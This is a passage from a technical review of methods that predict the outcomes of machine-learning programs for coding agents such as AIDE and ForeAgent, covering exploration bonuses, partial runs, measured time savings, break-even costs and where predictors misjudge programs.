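where v is the predicted improvement over the best real score, divided by the size of that score, and u is the probability that the program will not finish cleanly. The constant β sets the size of the bonus, and β = 0 means no bonus. The rule applies only to candidates that MLE-World predicts will finish with a score.

With β = 0.5, bike program B has a v of (0.44 − 0.42)/0.44 = 0.045 and a bonus of 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, for a total of 0.060. Program A has a v of 0.023 and a bonus of 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, for a total of 0.123. The agent picks A, although A has the worse predicted error and is more likely to crash.

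This is an indirect way to explore, because u measures uncertainty about whether the program will run, while the bonus in the usual form of the method measures uncertainty about the score. The justification is that MLE-World's predicted scores were less accurate for programs with lower confidence, so their true scores are more likely to be better than predicted, but also more likely to be worse.

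In the cleanest test, Ko and colleagues changed only β in the improvement step and ran each version for eight hours on 17 tasks, three times per task. The mean percentile was 38.6 (standard error 3.5) with β = 0 and 45.4 (standard error 2.4) with β = 1. The difference of 6.8 is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

The number of valid submissions is another reason for caution. With the bonus, 44 of the 51 searches ended with a valid submission, compared with 38 without it, and invalid ones count as zero. Among valid submissions alone, the average is about 52.6 with the bonus and 51.8 without it, so nearly the whole gain comes from having six more valid submissions. In this test the bonus acted only after AIDE had a working program to improve, so it is not obvious why it would lead to more valid submissions.

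Increasing the bonus does not always improve results. In three-hour searches with the bonus at every step, the mean percentile was 37.3 with β = 0.25, 41.7 with 0.5, 38.1 with 1 and 34.8 with 2, again with wide margins of error. The bonus also has no effect when no candidate has a usable predicted score, which happened in 80 of Ko and colleagues' 153 tests with four candidates.

### Partial runs

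A partial run trains a candidate on less data or for fewer rounds, as in the pilot runs that Foster and colleagues tested. It produces new evidence about the candidate, which a prediction does not.

Researchers in neural architecture search have long used partial runs. The simplest method is early stopping, which trains each network for only some of the planned epochs (passes through the training data), such as half, and ranks the networks by their scores at that point. This can underrate networks that improve slowly but finish with better scores than the others.

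Suppose the errors of two bike networks fall as follows:

| Epochs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.460 | 0.450 |
| Fast network | 0.485 | 0.475 | 0.470 | 0.468 | 0.466 |

An agent that stops both after 20 epochs keeps the fast network, which is the wrong choice for an 80-epoch run. *Learning-curve extrapolation* fits a formula to the first part of each curve and extends it. The first three errors fit 0.44 + 0.8/t exactly for the slow network and 0.465 + 0.1/t for the fast one, where t is the number of epochs. The formulas predict errors of 0.450 and 0.466 after 80 epochs, so the agent keeps the slow network. Real curves are noisier, and a program that lowers its learning rate near the end may improve suddenly, with no sign of it in the early part of the curve.

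*Successive halving* spreads partial runs over a whole batch. With eight networks and a full run of 80 epochs, it could work like this:

1. Train all eight for 10 epochs, which costs 80 epochs in total, and keep the best four.
2. Train those four for 10 more epochs, which costs 40, and keep the best two.
3. Train those two for 20 more epochs, which costs 40, and keep the better one.
4. Train the last one for its remaining 40 epochs.

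The total is 200 epochs, compared with 640 for eight full runs, provided each program can resume where it stopped. If every round started from scratch, the total would be 320. The first round could eliminate the slow network in the table, because only four other programs would need errors below 0.52. A longer first round makes this false rejection less likely but uses more epochs.

Training on a sample of the data carries a similar risk. A large network may need all the rows to outperform a set of decision trees, so a small sample can favour the simpler program.

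### What architecture search found

*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) tested 31 predictors and distinguished set-up time, which a predictor needs before its first prediction, from query time, which it needs for each new network. Predictors trained on the results of finished networks have a long set-up time but usually take less than a second per query. Learning-curve methods need no set-up, but each query takes minutes or hours. Zero-cost methods need almost no time for either, because they compute statistics from a single small batch of data.

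On one benchmark of small image networks, White and colleagues compared 31 predictors under 154 combinations of set-up time and time per query. Only seven predictors were the best for any combination. With enough set-up time to train about 56 networks and ten seconds per query, the best was XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.73 with the true order, which means it ordered 86.5% of pairs correctly if there were no ties.

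That accuracy does not carry over to machine-learning agents, because every network on the benchmark combined the same few operations in a small fixed layout. The trade-off between set-up and queries still applies, since ForeCritic and MLE-World need a lot of computation to set up and little per query, while a pilot run needs little to set up and a lot per query. White and colleagues also found that combining different families of predictors gave much better results than any single one. They suggest rough, quick estimates for many networks early in a search, and more accurate ones for fewer networks later.

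### KompeteAI: early scores and cheaper debugging

Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, combined a partial run with a language model's judgment. Their agent builds each program in stages, so several models can share one set of input features. To judge a new model, it gives a language model three kinds of information:

- a description of the model, with the scores and logs from a shortened training run
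- the results of "anchors", which are examples of different kinds of models already trained on the same dataset
- the score of one fixed reference model, trained on the same features as the new model

The language model uses these inputs to predict the score of a full run. The reference model helps separate the effect of the features from the effect of the candidate model. For example, if the reference model's error drops from 0.48 to 0.46 when the agent adds hour-of-the-week averages to the bike data, the language model can attribute part of a new network's good early score to those features. The anchors show how much similar models usually improve by the end of training.

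KompeteAI also shortens runs to find bugs. It cuts the number of training iterations so that a program finishes quickly. It then repairs any errors and restores the original settings. If the same error keeps recurring, the agent rewrites the code instead of repairing it. Kulibaba and colleagues report that early scoring and faster debugging together made evaluation 6.9 times faster. The debugging carries less risk than the scoring, because a shortened run can reveal a missing column without ranking any programs.

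### Which option to buy

When full runs take only a minute or two, the agent should usually run every candidate. A ForeCritic comparison takes about a second, but writing a new program to compare can take as long as running it. The score from a real run also lets the agent correct its approach immediately.

A shortened run is often a better way to find crashes than a prediction. Training for a few seconds on a small sample and then running the program's final steps would almost certainly expose the fault in D. A shortened run would also help with timeouts. If one epoch of C takes ten minutes and the program is set to run 60, the agent can work out that a full run needs ten hours. A prediction is the better choice when loading the data alone takes several minutes, or when the fault appears only at full scale, as some memory errors do.

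When runs take hours, ranking programs with a trained predictor such as ForeCritic takes the least compute if the agent has many results from the same or similar tasks. On a new task without such results, pilot runs are safer. If ten candidates each need a four-hour run, running them all takes 40 hours, while a knockout of nine comparisons, each with five minutes of pilot runs, takes 45 minutes. If the pilot runs raised accuracy as much as they did for GPT-5 in the tests by Foster and colleagues, from about 65% to 78.5%, the expected gain over a random pick would rise from about 0.70σ to 1.20σ in the Gaussian model.

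Candidates that improve slowly at first are the main exception. If the batch mixes small tree models with large networks, a five-minute run may favour the trees, so the agent should compare the networks with one another or extrapolate their learning curves.

A full run is most useful when the agent will build many later revisions on a program, because a mistake there affects all of them. AIDE builds its improvements on the best program it has, so MLE-World's rule of always running any program predicted to be the new best selects roughly the right programs.

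## Measured savings and their effect on final scores

Four teams have compared complete searches with and without a predictor. Each reports that the predictor made the agent faster and that final scores stayed the same or rose. But the teams measure speed in different ways, and most of the score differences are small compared with the variation between searches.

| Predictor | Agent | Tasks | Searches per task | Time limit | Reported saving |
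|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ForeAgent | 5 | 3 | 12 hours | Best result after a sixth of the time |
| ForeCritic | AIDE, ML-Master, ForeAgent | 10 | 1 | 6 hours | Tasks finish 4.4 to 7.5 times sooner |
| MLE-World | AIDE | 17 | 3 | 12 hours | 30 to 40% less time in real runs |
| AI Research Preference Models | AIRA-dojo | 20 | 10 | 24 hours | Same score after about 15 hours |

### Time saved

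Zheng and colleagues claim that ForeAgent converges six times faster than AIDE, meaning that it reaches its best result in a sixth of the execution time, which would be about two hours of a 12-hour search. This is hard to turn into a saving, because a search that gets stuck also converges early. The user can't see the test scores, so can't know after two hours that nothing better will follow.

A more useful measure is how long an agent with a predictor takes to reach the final score of the same agent without one. Foster and colleagues report this for AIRA-dojo, a tree-search agent that, like AIDE, always revises its best program. With a predictor choosing among 15 candidates at each step, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it otherwise reached in 24, making it 1.6 times as fast.

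Lee and colleagues timed each of their ten tasks from start to submission. The tasks come from MLE-Dojo, a set of interactive machine-learning tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the programs.

| Agent | Seconds per task, original | With Jev | With ForeCritic | Mean score, original | With Jev | With ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 3,164 | 738 | 725 | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 | 839 | 497 | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
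| ForeAgent | 4,111 | 2,094 | 884 | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 |

ForeCritic made AIDE 4.4 times faster, ML-Master 7.5 times faster and ForeAgent 4.7 times faster. These speed-ups are not evidence that its predictions are good, because any fast selector would save a similar amount of time in AIDE and ML-Master, where ForeCritic replaces every run before the final one. Jev, which is right on only 56% of pairs, cut AIDE's time to 738 seconds, almost the same as ForeCritic's 725.

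The original agents took about an hour per task, far less than the six-hour limit. Checking plain AIDE's score after 725 seconds would have shown whether a shorter search could save as much time as ForeCritic did without lowering the final score.

A few long tasks also dominate the averages. With ForeCritic, AIDE spent 45 minutes on one task, finding cacti in aerial photographs, more than a third of its total time for all ten tasks. ForeAgent spent about 70% of its time on two tasks. One slower or faster program could noticeably change these speed-ups.

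The original ForeAgent, with a language model as judge, took longer than plain AIDE. Writing and judging ten programs per step probably took more time than it saved, because runs on these tasks are short.

Ko and colleagues gave every search 12 hours and measured how much of that time the agent spent on real runs. Plain AIDE spent 9.94 hours. When the agent used MLE-World to help choose one program per step, this fell to between 7.84 and 8.90 hours, depending on the selection rule. Adding the confidence gate reduced it to between 4.77 and 6.22 hours. The reported saving of 30 to 40% is the effect of the gate alone; compared with plain AIDE, the gated agents spent 37 to 52% less time on real runs. Each search still takes 12 hours, but the hardware that runs the candidates is free for more of that time.

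Much of AIDE's running time had gone to programs that never finished. In an earlier set of eight-hour searches, plain AIDE hit the time limit for a single run about four times per search, and those runs took up 3.33 of its 6.65 hours of execution. Reducing the time lost to timeouts accounts for 63 to 75% of the time the gated agents saved in that set. A shorter time limit per run might have saved much of this time without a predictor. Toledo and colleagues tried a shorter limit and it did no visible harm, but Ko and colleagues did not compare MLE-World with one.

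### Search breadth

Zheng and colleagues also report that ForeAgent explored 3.2 times as many nodes as AIDE. They say in one place that it did so in the same amount of time, and in another that it took a sixth of the time. The second version would mean that ForeAgent explored nodes about 19 times as fast.

The mean counts in the paper's appendix are 44.0 nodes for AIDE and 99.6 for ForeAgent, a ratio of only 2.3. The paper gives no formula for the 3.2, but it may be an average of the ratios for each task. Such an average gives a lot of weight to tasks on which AIDE completed few programs. For example, if the count rises from 10 to 60 on one task and from 90 to 140 on another, the ratios are 6 and about 1.6, which average 3.8, although the total only doubles. The actual counts do vary widely between searches, with standard deviations of 34 for AIDE and 71 for ForeAgent.

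Neither ratio includes all the candidates ForeAgent considered, because only one of the ten in each batch enters the tree. ForeAgent runs each candidate that enters the tree, so it seems to have run more programs than AIDE. If both agents used all 12 hours, the average time per node was about 16 minutes for AIDE and seven for ForeAgent, so the programs ForeAgent chose must have finished or crashed sooner.

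MLE-World increased the number of candidate programs considered while reducing the number run. In eight hours, best-of-N with the gate considered about 460 candidates and ran 24, while plain AIDE wrote and ran 145.

### Scores with untrained predictors

ForeAgent and AIRA-dojo used general language models as predictors, without training them on past runs. Zheng and colleagues measured final results by the beat ratio, the share of human contestants that a submission outperforms.

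| Task | AIDE | ForeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of COVID-19 vaccine molecules | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Icebergs in radar images | 0.475 | 0.531 |
| Ventilator Pressure | 0.308 | 0.295 |
| Aerial Cactus | 0.698 | 0.877 |
| Cancer in tissue images | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Mean | 0.695 | 0.739 |

The claimed 6% improvement is relative, as the mean score rose by 0.044 from 0.695. Two of the five tasks left almost no room to improve, and the result on Ventilator Pressure was slightly worse. About four fifths of the gain came from Aerial Cactus.

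Ko and colleagues, who also used that task, note that 150 of the 1,221 teams on its leaderboard share a perfect score, so no submission can beat more than 87.7% of them. ForeAgent reached this maximum in all three searches, but a submission that scores 0.99996 out of 1 also ranks at the 87.7th percentile. With so many teams near the top, the rise from 0.698 to 0.877 may reflect a very small difference in how well the programs recognize cacti.

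The gain of 0.044 has a standard error of about 0.03, estimated from the spread between searches, so it could be due to chance. The variant that ran two candidates per step explored 157.9 nodes on average but did worse than plain AIDE, with a mean of 0.642.

The evidence for better individual steps is stronger. Zheng and colleagues found that changes meant to improve a program raised its test score 30.4% of the time in AIDE and 53.5% of the time in ForeAgent. The difference is more than four standard errors, based on 15 searches per agent.

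The Gaussian model predicts a rise of about this size. If 30.4% of revisions beat the program they revise, the average revision is 0.51σ worse than that program. Choosing among ten revisions with a 61.5%-accurate predictor makes the chosen revision 0.54σ better on average, which raises the share of improvements to about 51%. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the two agents revised different programs and a weaker program is easier to improve. Better revisions also don't guarantee a better submission, because ForeAgent still chooses its final program by validation score.

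Foster and colleagues ran a much larger test, with ten searches on each of 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark based on published machine-learning papers. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the candidates. All agents used a fixed data split like AIRA2's. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark was released.

Without a predictor, AIRA-dojo's average score was 0.684. It rose to 0.711 when the predictor only read the candidates and the search history, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments. The agent with pilot runs improved slowly at first because every pilot used some of the 24 hours, but it finished with the highest score. It used pilots only to choose among drafts and improvements, and picked repairs at random.

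Foster and colleagues also measured how much any selector could gain at this point in the search. They ran all 15 candidates at every step, kept the one with the best validation score, and counted only that candidate's running time against the limit. This raised the average by 0.064, to 0.748. Choosing by test score instead raised it to 0.759. The predictor achieved 42% of the 0.064 gain without pilot runs and 70% with them.

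These fractions are close to what the Gaussian model suggests. GPT-5's accuracies in the separate tests correspond to correlations of 0.45 without pilot runs and 0.78 with five minutes of them. The match is only rough support, because a model other than GPT-5 did the judging and the Gaussian model describes a single choice rather than a whole search.

This is the most convincing of the four comparisons. It includes the most searches, and the guided agent had no extra information about the tasks because the predictor wasn't trained on earlier runs of them.

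### Scores with trained predictors

With ForeCritic, the mean scores of AIDE and ML-Master stayed within 0.01 of their original values, and ForeAgent's rose from 0.527 to 0.607. These means are hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues averaged each competition's own metric. A higher number is better on seven of the ten tasks and worse on the other three. If the error on one of those three rose by 0.8, the mean would rise by 0.08, as much as ForeAgent's did.

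Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics differ in scale and direction, and treat the comparison as descriptive. They give per-task results only for the agents with ForeCritic, so readers can't check which tasks account for the changes. They ran one search per task, so readers also can't tell how much the means would vary across repeated experiments.

The control with Jev is informative despite having the same weaknesses. Jev lowered the mean score in all three agents, by 0.101 in AIDE, 0.132 in ML-Master and 0.055 in ForeAgent. Since Jev saved AIDE as much time as ForeCritic did, the difference in their scores probably comes from the quality of their choices. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy makes the savings safe.

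Only one of these ten tasks was in ForeCritic's training data. It correctly judged 70.3% of the 91 pairs of new programs from these tasks. An accuracy of about 70% may therefore be enough to keep scores roughly level, at least over short searches.

Ko and colleagues put results on a common scale, the percentile on the human leaderboard, and counted invalid submissions as zero. Each mean in the next table covers 51 searches of 12 hours each, and the ± values are standard errors. For the gated agents, Ko and colleagues report standard errors only for the change.

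| Selection rule | Percentile, no gate | Gain over AIDE | Percentile, gate | Change due to gate | Hours of real runs, no gate / gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AIDE | 45.4 ± 4.8 | – | – | – | 9.94 / – |
| Repeated revision | 51.3 ± 5.7 | +5.9 ± 4.1 | 55.4 | +4.1 ± 6.4 | 8.29 / 5.68 |
| Pairwise judging | 47.1 ± 2.8 | +1.7 ± 2.5 | 48.3 | +1.2 ± 4.1 | 7.84 / 5.14 |
| Fusion | 47.5 ± 3.3 | +2.1 ± 3.1 | 52.1 | +4.7 ± 1.3 | 7.93 / 4.77 |
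| Best-of-N | 50.2 ± 1.8 | +4.8 ± 3.3 | 52.9 | +2.7 ± 2.1 | 8.87 / 5.98 |
| UCB | 52.1 ± 0.8 | +6.7 ± 2.5 | 51.1 | −0.9 ± 2.4 | 8.90 / 6.22 |

The headline claim is a 22% higher mean, from 45.4 for plain AIDE to 55.4 for repeated revision with the gate. The 55.4 is the highest of ten variants' noisy averages, and such a figure is usually too high. The averages across the five rules, 49.6 without the gate and 52.0 with it, give a fairer estimate of the benefit. Without the gate, only UCB's gain is more than twice its standard error.

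All ten variants did better than plain AIDE, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they are all compared with the same 51 AIDE searches. The mean of those searches has a standard error of 4.8, and if AIDE happened to do badly in them, all ten gains are too large.

The claim that the gate does little harm has better support. The gate lowered the mean only for UCB, and by less than one standard error. But most of the standard errors are between two and six points, so the gate could still lower scores by a few points for some of the rules.

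Much of the improvement seems to come from producing valid submissions more often. Plain AIDE produced one in 84.3% of its searches, while repeated revision and Fusion did so in every search. Among valid submissions alone, plain AIDE averaged about 53.9, and the five ungated rules averaged between 47.5 and 53.3. The guided agents may still have written better programs, because their additional valid submissions probably came from harder tasks, where even a working program ranks low. In the eight-hour searches, the gated agents also scored higher than AIDE among valid submissions, averaging 49.3 to 54.6 compared with 47.0.

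The benefit is smaller when measured in medals. In the eight-hour searches without the gate, plain AIDE won 11 medals in 51 attempts and the guided agents won between 9 and 14. Ko and colleagues prefer percentiles because nine of the 17 tasks produced no medal for any agent and a single task supplied more than half of the golds. That is a good reason not to rank the rules by medals, but there is little evidence here that MLE-World helps a user who needs a top result.

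Ko and colleagues also tested a best-of-N agent that runs all four candidates and chooses by their validation scores. It reached the 41.9th percentile after eight hours, with a standard error of 3.5. The version that relied on MLE-World's predictions reached 39.5 without the gate and 47.2 with it. The searches differed in software and hardware, so the order of the three is uncertain, but running every candidate brought no clear advantage.

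### When the set-up pays for itself

None of these savings include the work of building the predictor. The number of tasks needed to recover it is

break-even = (training + runs that supply the labels) / saving per task

with everything in GPU-hours or GPU-seconds.

Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic for 4.18 hours on eight GPUs, which is 33.4 GPU-hours, or about 120,000 GPU-seconds. In AIDE, it saves 3,164 − 725 = 2,439 seconds per task. If each task occupies one GPU, the GPU time saved equals the GPU time used for training after about 49 tasks. In ML-Master and ForeAgent, where ForeCritic saves about 3,200 seconds per task, this takes 37 or 38 tasks.

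ForeCritic also needs a GPU. Its 446 comparisons across all 30 searches took only about 560 seconds, so many agents can share one copy. If a single agent reserves a second GPU for it throughout each task, the saving in AIDE falls to 1,714 GPU-seconds and the break-even point rises to about 70 tasks.

The labels came from programs that Zheng and colleagues had already run, so Lee and colleagues count no compute for them. A team starting from nothing would have to run its own programs. If it ran 895, the number in that collection, at ten minutes each on one GPU, this would add about 149 GPU-hours and raise the break-even point to about 270 tasks. At an hour per program, the break-even point would be nearly 1,400 tasks.

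MLE-World needed much more training. Ko and colleagues trained it for 42.7 hours on eight GPUs, or about 342 GPU-hours. Per search, the gated agents spent 3.7 to 5.2 fewer hours running programs than plain AIDE did. If each run again uses one GPU, it would take between 66 and 92 searches to save as much GPU time as the training used.

The logged runs account for the larger share of computing time. Plain AIDE's runs averaged 165 seconds in the eight-hour searches. If the 757,186 logged runs took as long, they used about 35,000 hours, and the agent would need roughly 6,700 to 9,300 searches to save that much time. This estimate is rough because other language models wrote many of the logged programs, but it does show that MLE-World makes sense mainly for a team that already has such logs from other work.

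The logs of half a million training runs on the same 17 tasks also gave the guided agents an advantage unrelated to prediction itself. They cover some 29,000 programs per task, as many as plain AIDE would write in about 200 eight-hour searches. The AIDE baseline started each task without this knowledge.

Someone with those logs could use them more directly, by starting AIDE from the best stored program for the task or giving it summaries of what had worked before. A 122-billion-parameter model wrote 77,239 of the logged programs, while the searches used a 9-billion-parameter model to write code, so the best stored program may be better than anything the search would find. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AIDE with access to the logs. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from predicting runs and how much from having data on so many past runs.

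Collecting 29,000 runs at 165 seconds each would take a company with a single bike-rental dataset more than 1,300 hours, and would save it four or five hours of execution in each later search.

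## Which programs predictors misjudge

A predictor's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular task or kind of program. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of all the pairs Zheng and colleagues tested, but its accuracy was 76.4% for programs that judge the similarity of patent phrases and only 38.7% for programs that predict forest cover from map data. Some of these errors have causes a developer can check for, while others may only reflect chance in a small sample of programs.

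### Accuracy by task

The table gives some of the highest and lowest results among the 26 tasks.

| Task | Programs | Pairs | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patent Matching | 50 | 1,223 | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| Denoising Dirty Docs | 45 | 974 | 76.0% | 53.8% |
| Leaf Classification | 17 | 136 | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| Volcanic Eruptions | 50 | 1,213 | 49.2% | 50.5% |
| PetFinder (popularity of pet photos) | 30 | 239 | 43.9% | 46.6% |
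| Tabular Playground (forest cover) | 24 | 275 | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Jigsaw Toxic Comment | 5 | 10 | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| NOMAD Conductors | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 50% on seven of the 26 tasks. The last two rows provide almost no evidence about either model because they cover so few programs. A judge that ordered the three NOMAD programs at random would get all three pairs right one time in six. With the five Jigsaw programs, ranking the best one last is enough to get four of the ten pairs wrong.

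Even 275 pairs give less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 24 programs. Each program appears in about 23 pairs, so misjudging one program can make many of the predictions wrong. If a judge ranked 24 programs at random, its accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about seven points. The 38.7% result is about one and a half standard deviations below 50%, and PetFinder's 43.9% is about one below. This standard deviation is too large if a model's choices don't form a consistent ranking, but neither result firmly shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 is worse than guessing. The result for patents is more than five standard deviations above 50%. Zheng and colleagues report much smaller margins, such as 0.4 points for forest cover, but these measure only how much the result changed when they asked the same questions again.

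The mix of programs probably explains some of the differences. On PetFinder, 27 of the 30 programs use LightGBM, a decision-tree method, so about four fifths of the possible pairs compare one LightGBM program with another. The 50 patent programs are of twelve kinds, from linear regression to large pretrained language models, so many of those comparisons should be easy. But both models were at chance on the volcano programs, even though these include decision trees, simple networks and transformers. Perhaps a written summary of 15 gigabytes of seismic recordings doesn't show which features of the signal matter.

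If DeepSeek-V3.2 is worse than guessing on forest cover, it must consistently prefer the wrong programs. It may be favoring LightGBM because tree-based models often beat neural networks on tabular data. Seventeen of the 24 programs are neural networks and seven use LightGBM, which gives 119 mixed pairs that match one type against the other. A model that relied on this rule would pick LightGBM in all of them. If the networks won three quarters of the mixed pairs and the model guessed on same-type pairs, its accuracy would be about 39%. Zheng and colleagues give no results for the mixed pairs, so this is only a possible explanation. In a search, such an error would lead the agent to repeatedly discard one family of programs without running any of them.

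A task that is easy for one predictor can be hard for another. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 22 points more accurate than GPT-5.1 on cleaning up scanned documents. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, which tested single changes to programs, the same task was one of the two hardest for Claude Opus 5.5, with an R² of 0.43. GPT-6 Astra's R² on leaf classification was 0.02, although DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 both picked the better leaf program more than 70% of the time. A good result on whole programs is therefore weak evidence that a predictor can judge single changes for the same task.

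Task difficulty is also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 60.4% of pairs from tasks labelled easy, 63.9% from medium tasks and 57.0% from hard ones.

### Accuracy by kind of program

Zheng and colleagues also grouped the pairs by the methods and algorithms the programs used. GPT-5.1 was right on 62.0% of the pairs with traditional methods and 57.7% of those with modern ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 62.8% of the pairs when the two programs used different algorithms and 60.7% when they used the same one. For GPT-5.1, that gap was only 0.3 points. Zheng and colleagues describe making fine distinctions between programs that use the same algorithm as a bottleneck, but these gaps are too small to support a strong version of that claim.

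They also report a "complexity tax": DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell to 59.6% on highly complex code, from 61.3% on code of medium complexity. But accuracy on highly complex code varied widely by task; it was 80.1% for text tasks and 50.0% for data-science tasks. A developer who knows only that a program is complex therefore can't tell how far to trust the prediction.

### Choosing from longer lists

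DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the best program first less often as the list of programs grew. Part of this drop is expected by chance, because a longer list has more wrong choices for first place. The last column uses the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.35 to estimate how often a judge would succeed if it kept the skill that DeepSeek-V3.2 showed on pairs.

| Programs in the list | Best program ranked first | By chance | Expected with constant skill |
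|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.3% | 50% | 61% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 25% | 39% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 20% | 34% |

Most of the drop in accuracy from 61.3% with two programs to 31.1% with five would happen even if the model were equally good at judging pairs and longer lists. Its accuracy was 1.6 times the chance rate with five programs, compared with 1.2 times with two. The remaining shortfall of about three to four points suggests that comparing several long programs in one prompt is somewhat harder for the model.

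Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model "lacks global discrimination capability". The Spearman correlation between its ranking and the true one was low at every list length, between 0.22 and 0.25, so its ability to rank programs is weak even for pairs. The model put all five programs in the right order in 3.0% of lists, compared with 0.8% by chance. An agent should not rely on the lower places in such a ranking, for example to decide which program to run second.

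### Underestimated effects

Predictors tend to underestimate large effects, which are what make the best ideas valuable. Bansal and colleagues plotted each model's predicted score changes against the measured ones and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions grow, on average, as fast as the measured changes. The slopes were 0.61 for Opus 5.5, 0.57 for Fable 5.1, 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.25 for GLM-5.3 and 0.21 for Kimi K3. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2σ.

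Even the best possible predictions can have a slope below 1, so a low slope alone is no reason for a model to make bolder predictions. Suppose one idea will improve the score by 2σ and another not at all, but nothing in the code tells them apart. The best prediction for both is 1σ, which underestimates the better idea. When a predictor always gives the correct average like this, its slope equals its R². Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 is higher than its R² of 0.49, so its predictions are already somewhat too bold. Dividing R² by the slope gives 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the real gain averages about 0.8σ. For Kimi K3 it averages about 0.6σ. Lowering the predicted gains would therefore make them more accurate on average, even though the very largest real gains will exceed their predictions.

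If the model shrinks every gain by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. Suppose one change to the bike program would gain 0.5σ and another 2σ. If the model multiplies both by 0.6, it predicts 0.3σ and 1.2σ, and the agent still picks the second. But the ranking can change if the model shrinks unusual ideas more than familiar ones. Suppose it predicts 0.4σ for the first change, a routine adjustment, and 0.3σ for the second, which is unlike any successful change it has encountered. The agent will then run the first, even though the second would gain more.

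The size of the errors varies widely across the published examples. Opus 5.5 came close on the giver's-name input for the pizza task, but it predicted a gain of only 0.18σ for a taxi-fare program that gained 0.43σ from measuring distances to the airports. It predicted a loss of 0.31σ from label smoothing (softening the training labels slightly) in a leaf classifier, about a quarter of the actual loss of 1.16σ. These examples come from different tasks, so they don't prove that Opus 5.5 would rank ideas in the wrong order within one task.

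Even uniform shrinkage can mislead an agent that compares predicted scores with measured ones. Suppose typical bike programs have an error of 0.45, the best measured error is 0.41, and a new program would reach 0.39. A predictor that halves every distance from the typical score would predict 0.42. The new program would still rank first among the candidates in its batch, but under MLE-World's rules the agent would not count it as a new best and might never run it.

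Small effects are also hard to predict. Many of the ideas in the study changed the score by less than 0.25σ, and Bansal and colleagues note that the direction of such a change may depend on how the data was split. All five models predicted the direction more accurately when the researchers excluded these ideas. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal candidates lowers the score only slightly.

### Facts that the code does not show

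Some outcomes are hard to predict because they depend on things outside the program text. Ko and colleagues broke down MLE-World's accuracy by what happened in the real run:

| Real outcome | Test programs | Correct exception type | Matching terminal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxError | 161 | 100% | 90.1% |
| NameError | 115 | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| Clean run | 525 | 95.6% | 86.8% |
| ValueError | 230 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
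| RuntimeError | 53 | 77.4% | 58.5% |
| Timeout or interruption | 81 | 61.7% | 46.1% |
| IndexError | 26 | 50.0% | 41.0% |

More training examples of an error type did not always make predictions more accurate. Syntax errors made up only 8.2% of the crashes in the training data, yet MLE-World recognized every one in the test. ValueErrors made up 28.0%, but it missed more than a fifth of those in the test. Syntax errors are visible in the code itself, as are NameErrors, which occur when code uses an undefined variable. ValueErrors often depend on the data. For example, a bike program might delete rows with missing weather readings and then fail because two columns no longer have the same length.

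Of the three main outcomes, MLE-World predicts timeouts least well, behind crashes as a group and clean runs. To predict a timeout, it has to estimate the run time from the size of the network, the number of training rounds and the amount of data. Its input gives the time limit but not the speed of the processor. A network that takes 3.5 hours on the hardware used for MLE-World's training logs would finish within a four-hour limit, but on a processor a fifth slower it would need about 4.4 hours.

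Not every timeout can be predicted from code alone. Ko and colleagues found that the same program sometimes finished in one run and timed out in another, and they kept one record of each outcome. A few unpredicted timeouts can ruin a search. In one eight-hour search on toxic comments, guided by MLE-World, six timeouts took 5.53 hours, and the agent ended with no valid submission.

A program can also finish without an error and still be useless. In three searches on scanned documents, the agent kept producing submission files with missing identifiers or the wrong number of rows. At most steps of these failed searches, no candidate had a usable predicted score, so the agent chose the program most likely to finish without an exception. That probability does not account for whether the submission file is correct.

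MLE-World was also less accurate on programs the agent wrote to fix a fault. It predicted the terminal output correctly for 72.3% of these repairs, compared with 83.2% of improvements to working programs. A confident prediction that a repair has worked therefore deserves more suspicion than the overall accuracy of 77.9% suggests.

### When ideas become experiments

People also misjudge work that nobody has carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and described the results in a four-page paper. Expert reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

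Si and colleagues compared these ratings with the ones the same ideas had received as proposals. Scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas had scored higher as proposals, but they lost that lead after execution, and the experts' ideas then scored higher on many of the measures. The model's ideas had evidently looked better as proposals than they were. This bias is more serious for a selector than random error because it favours the same kind of candidate every time.

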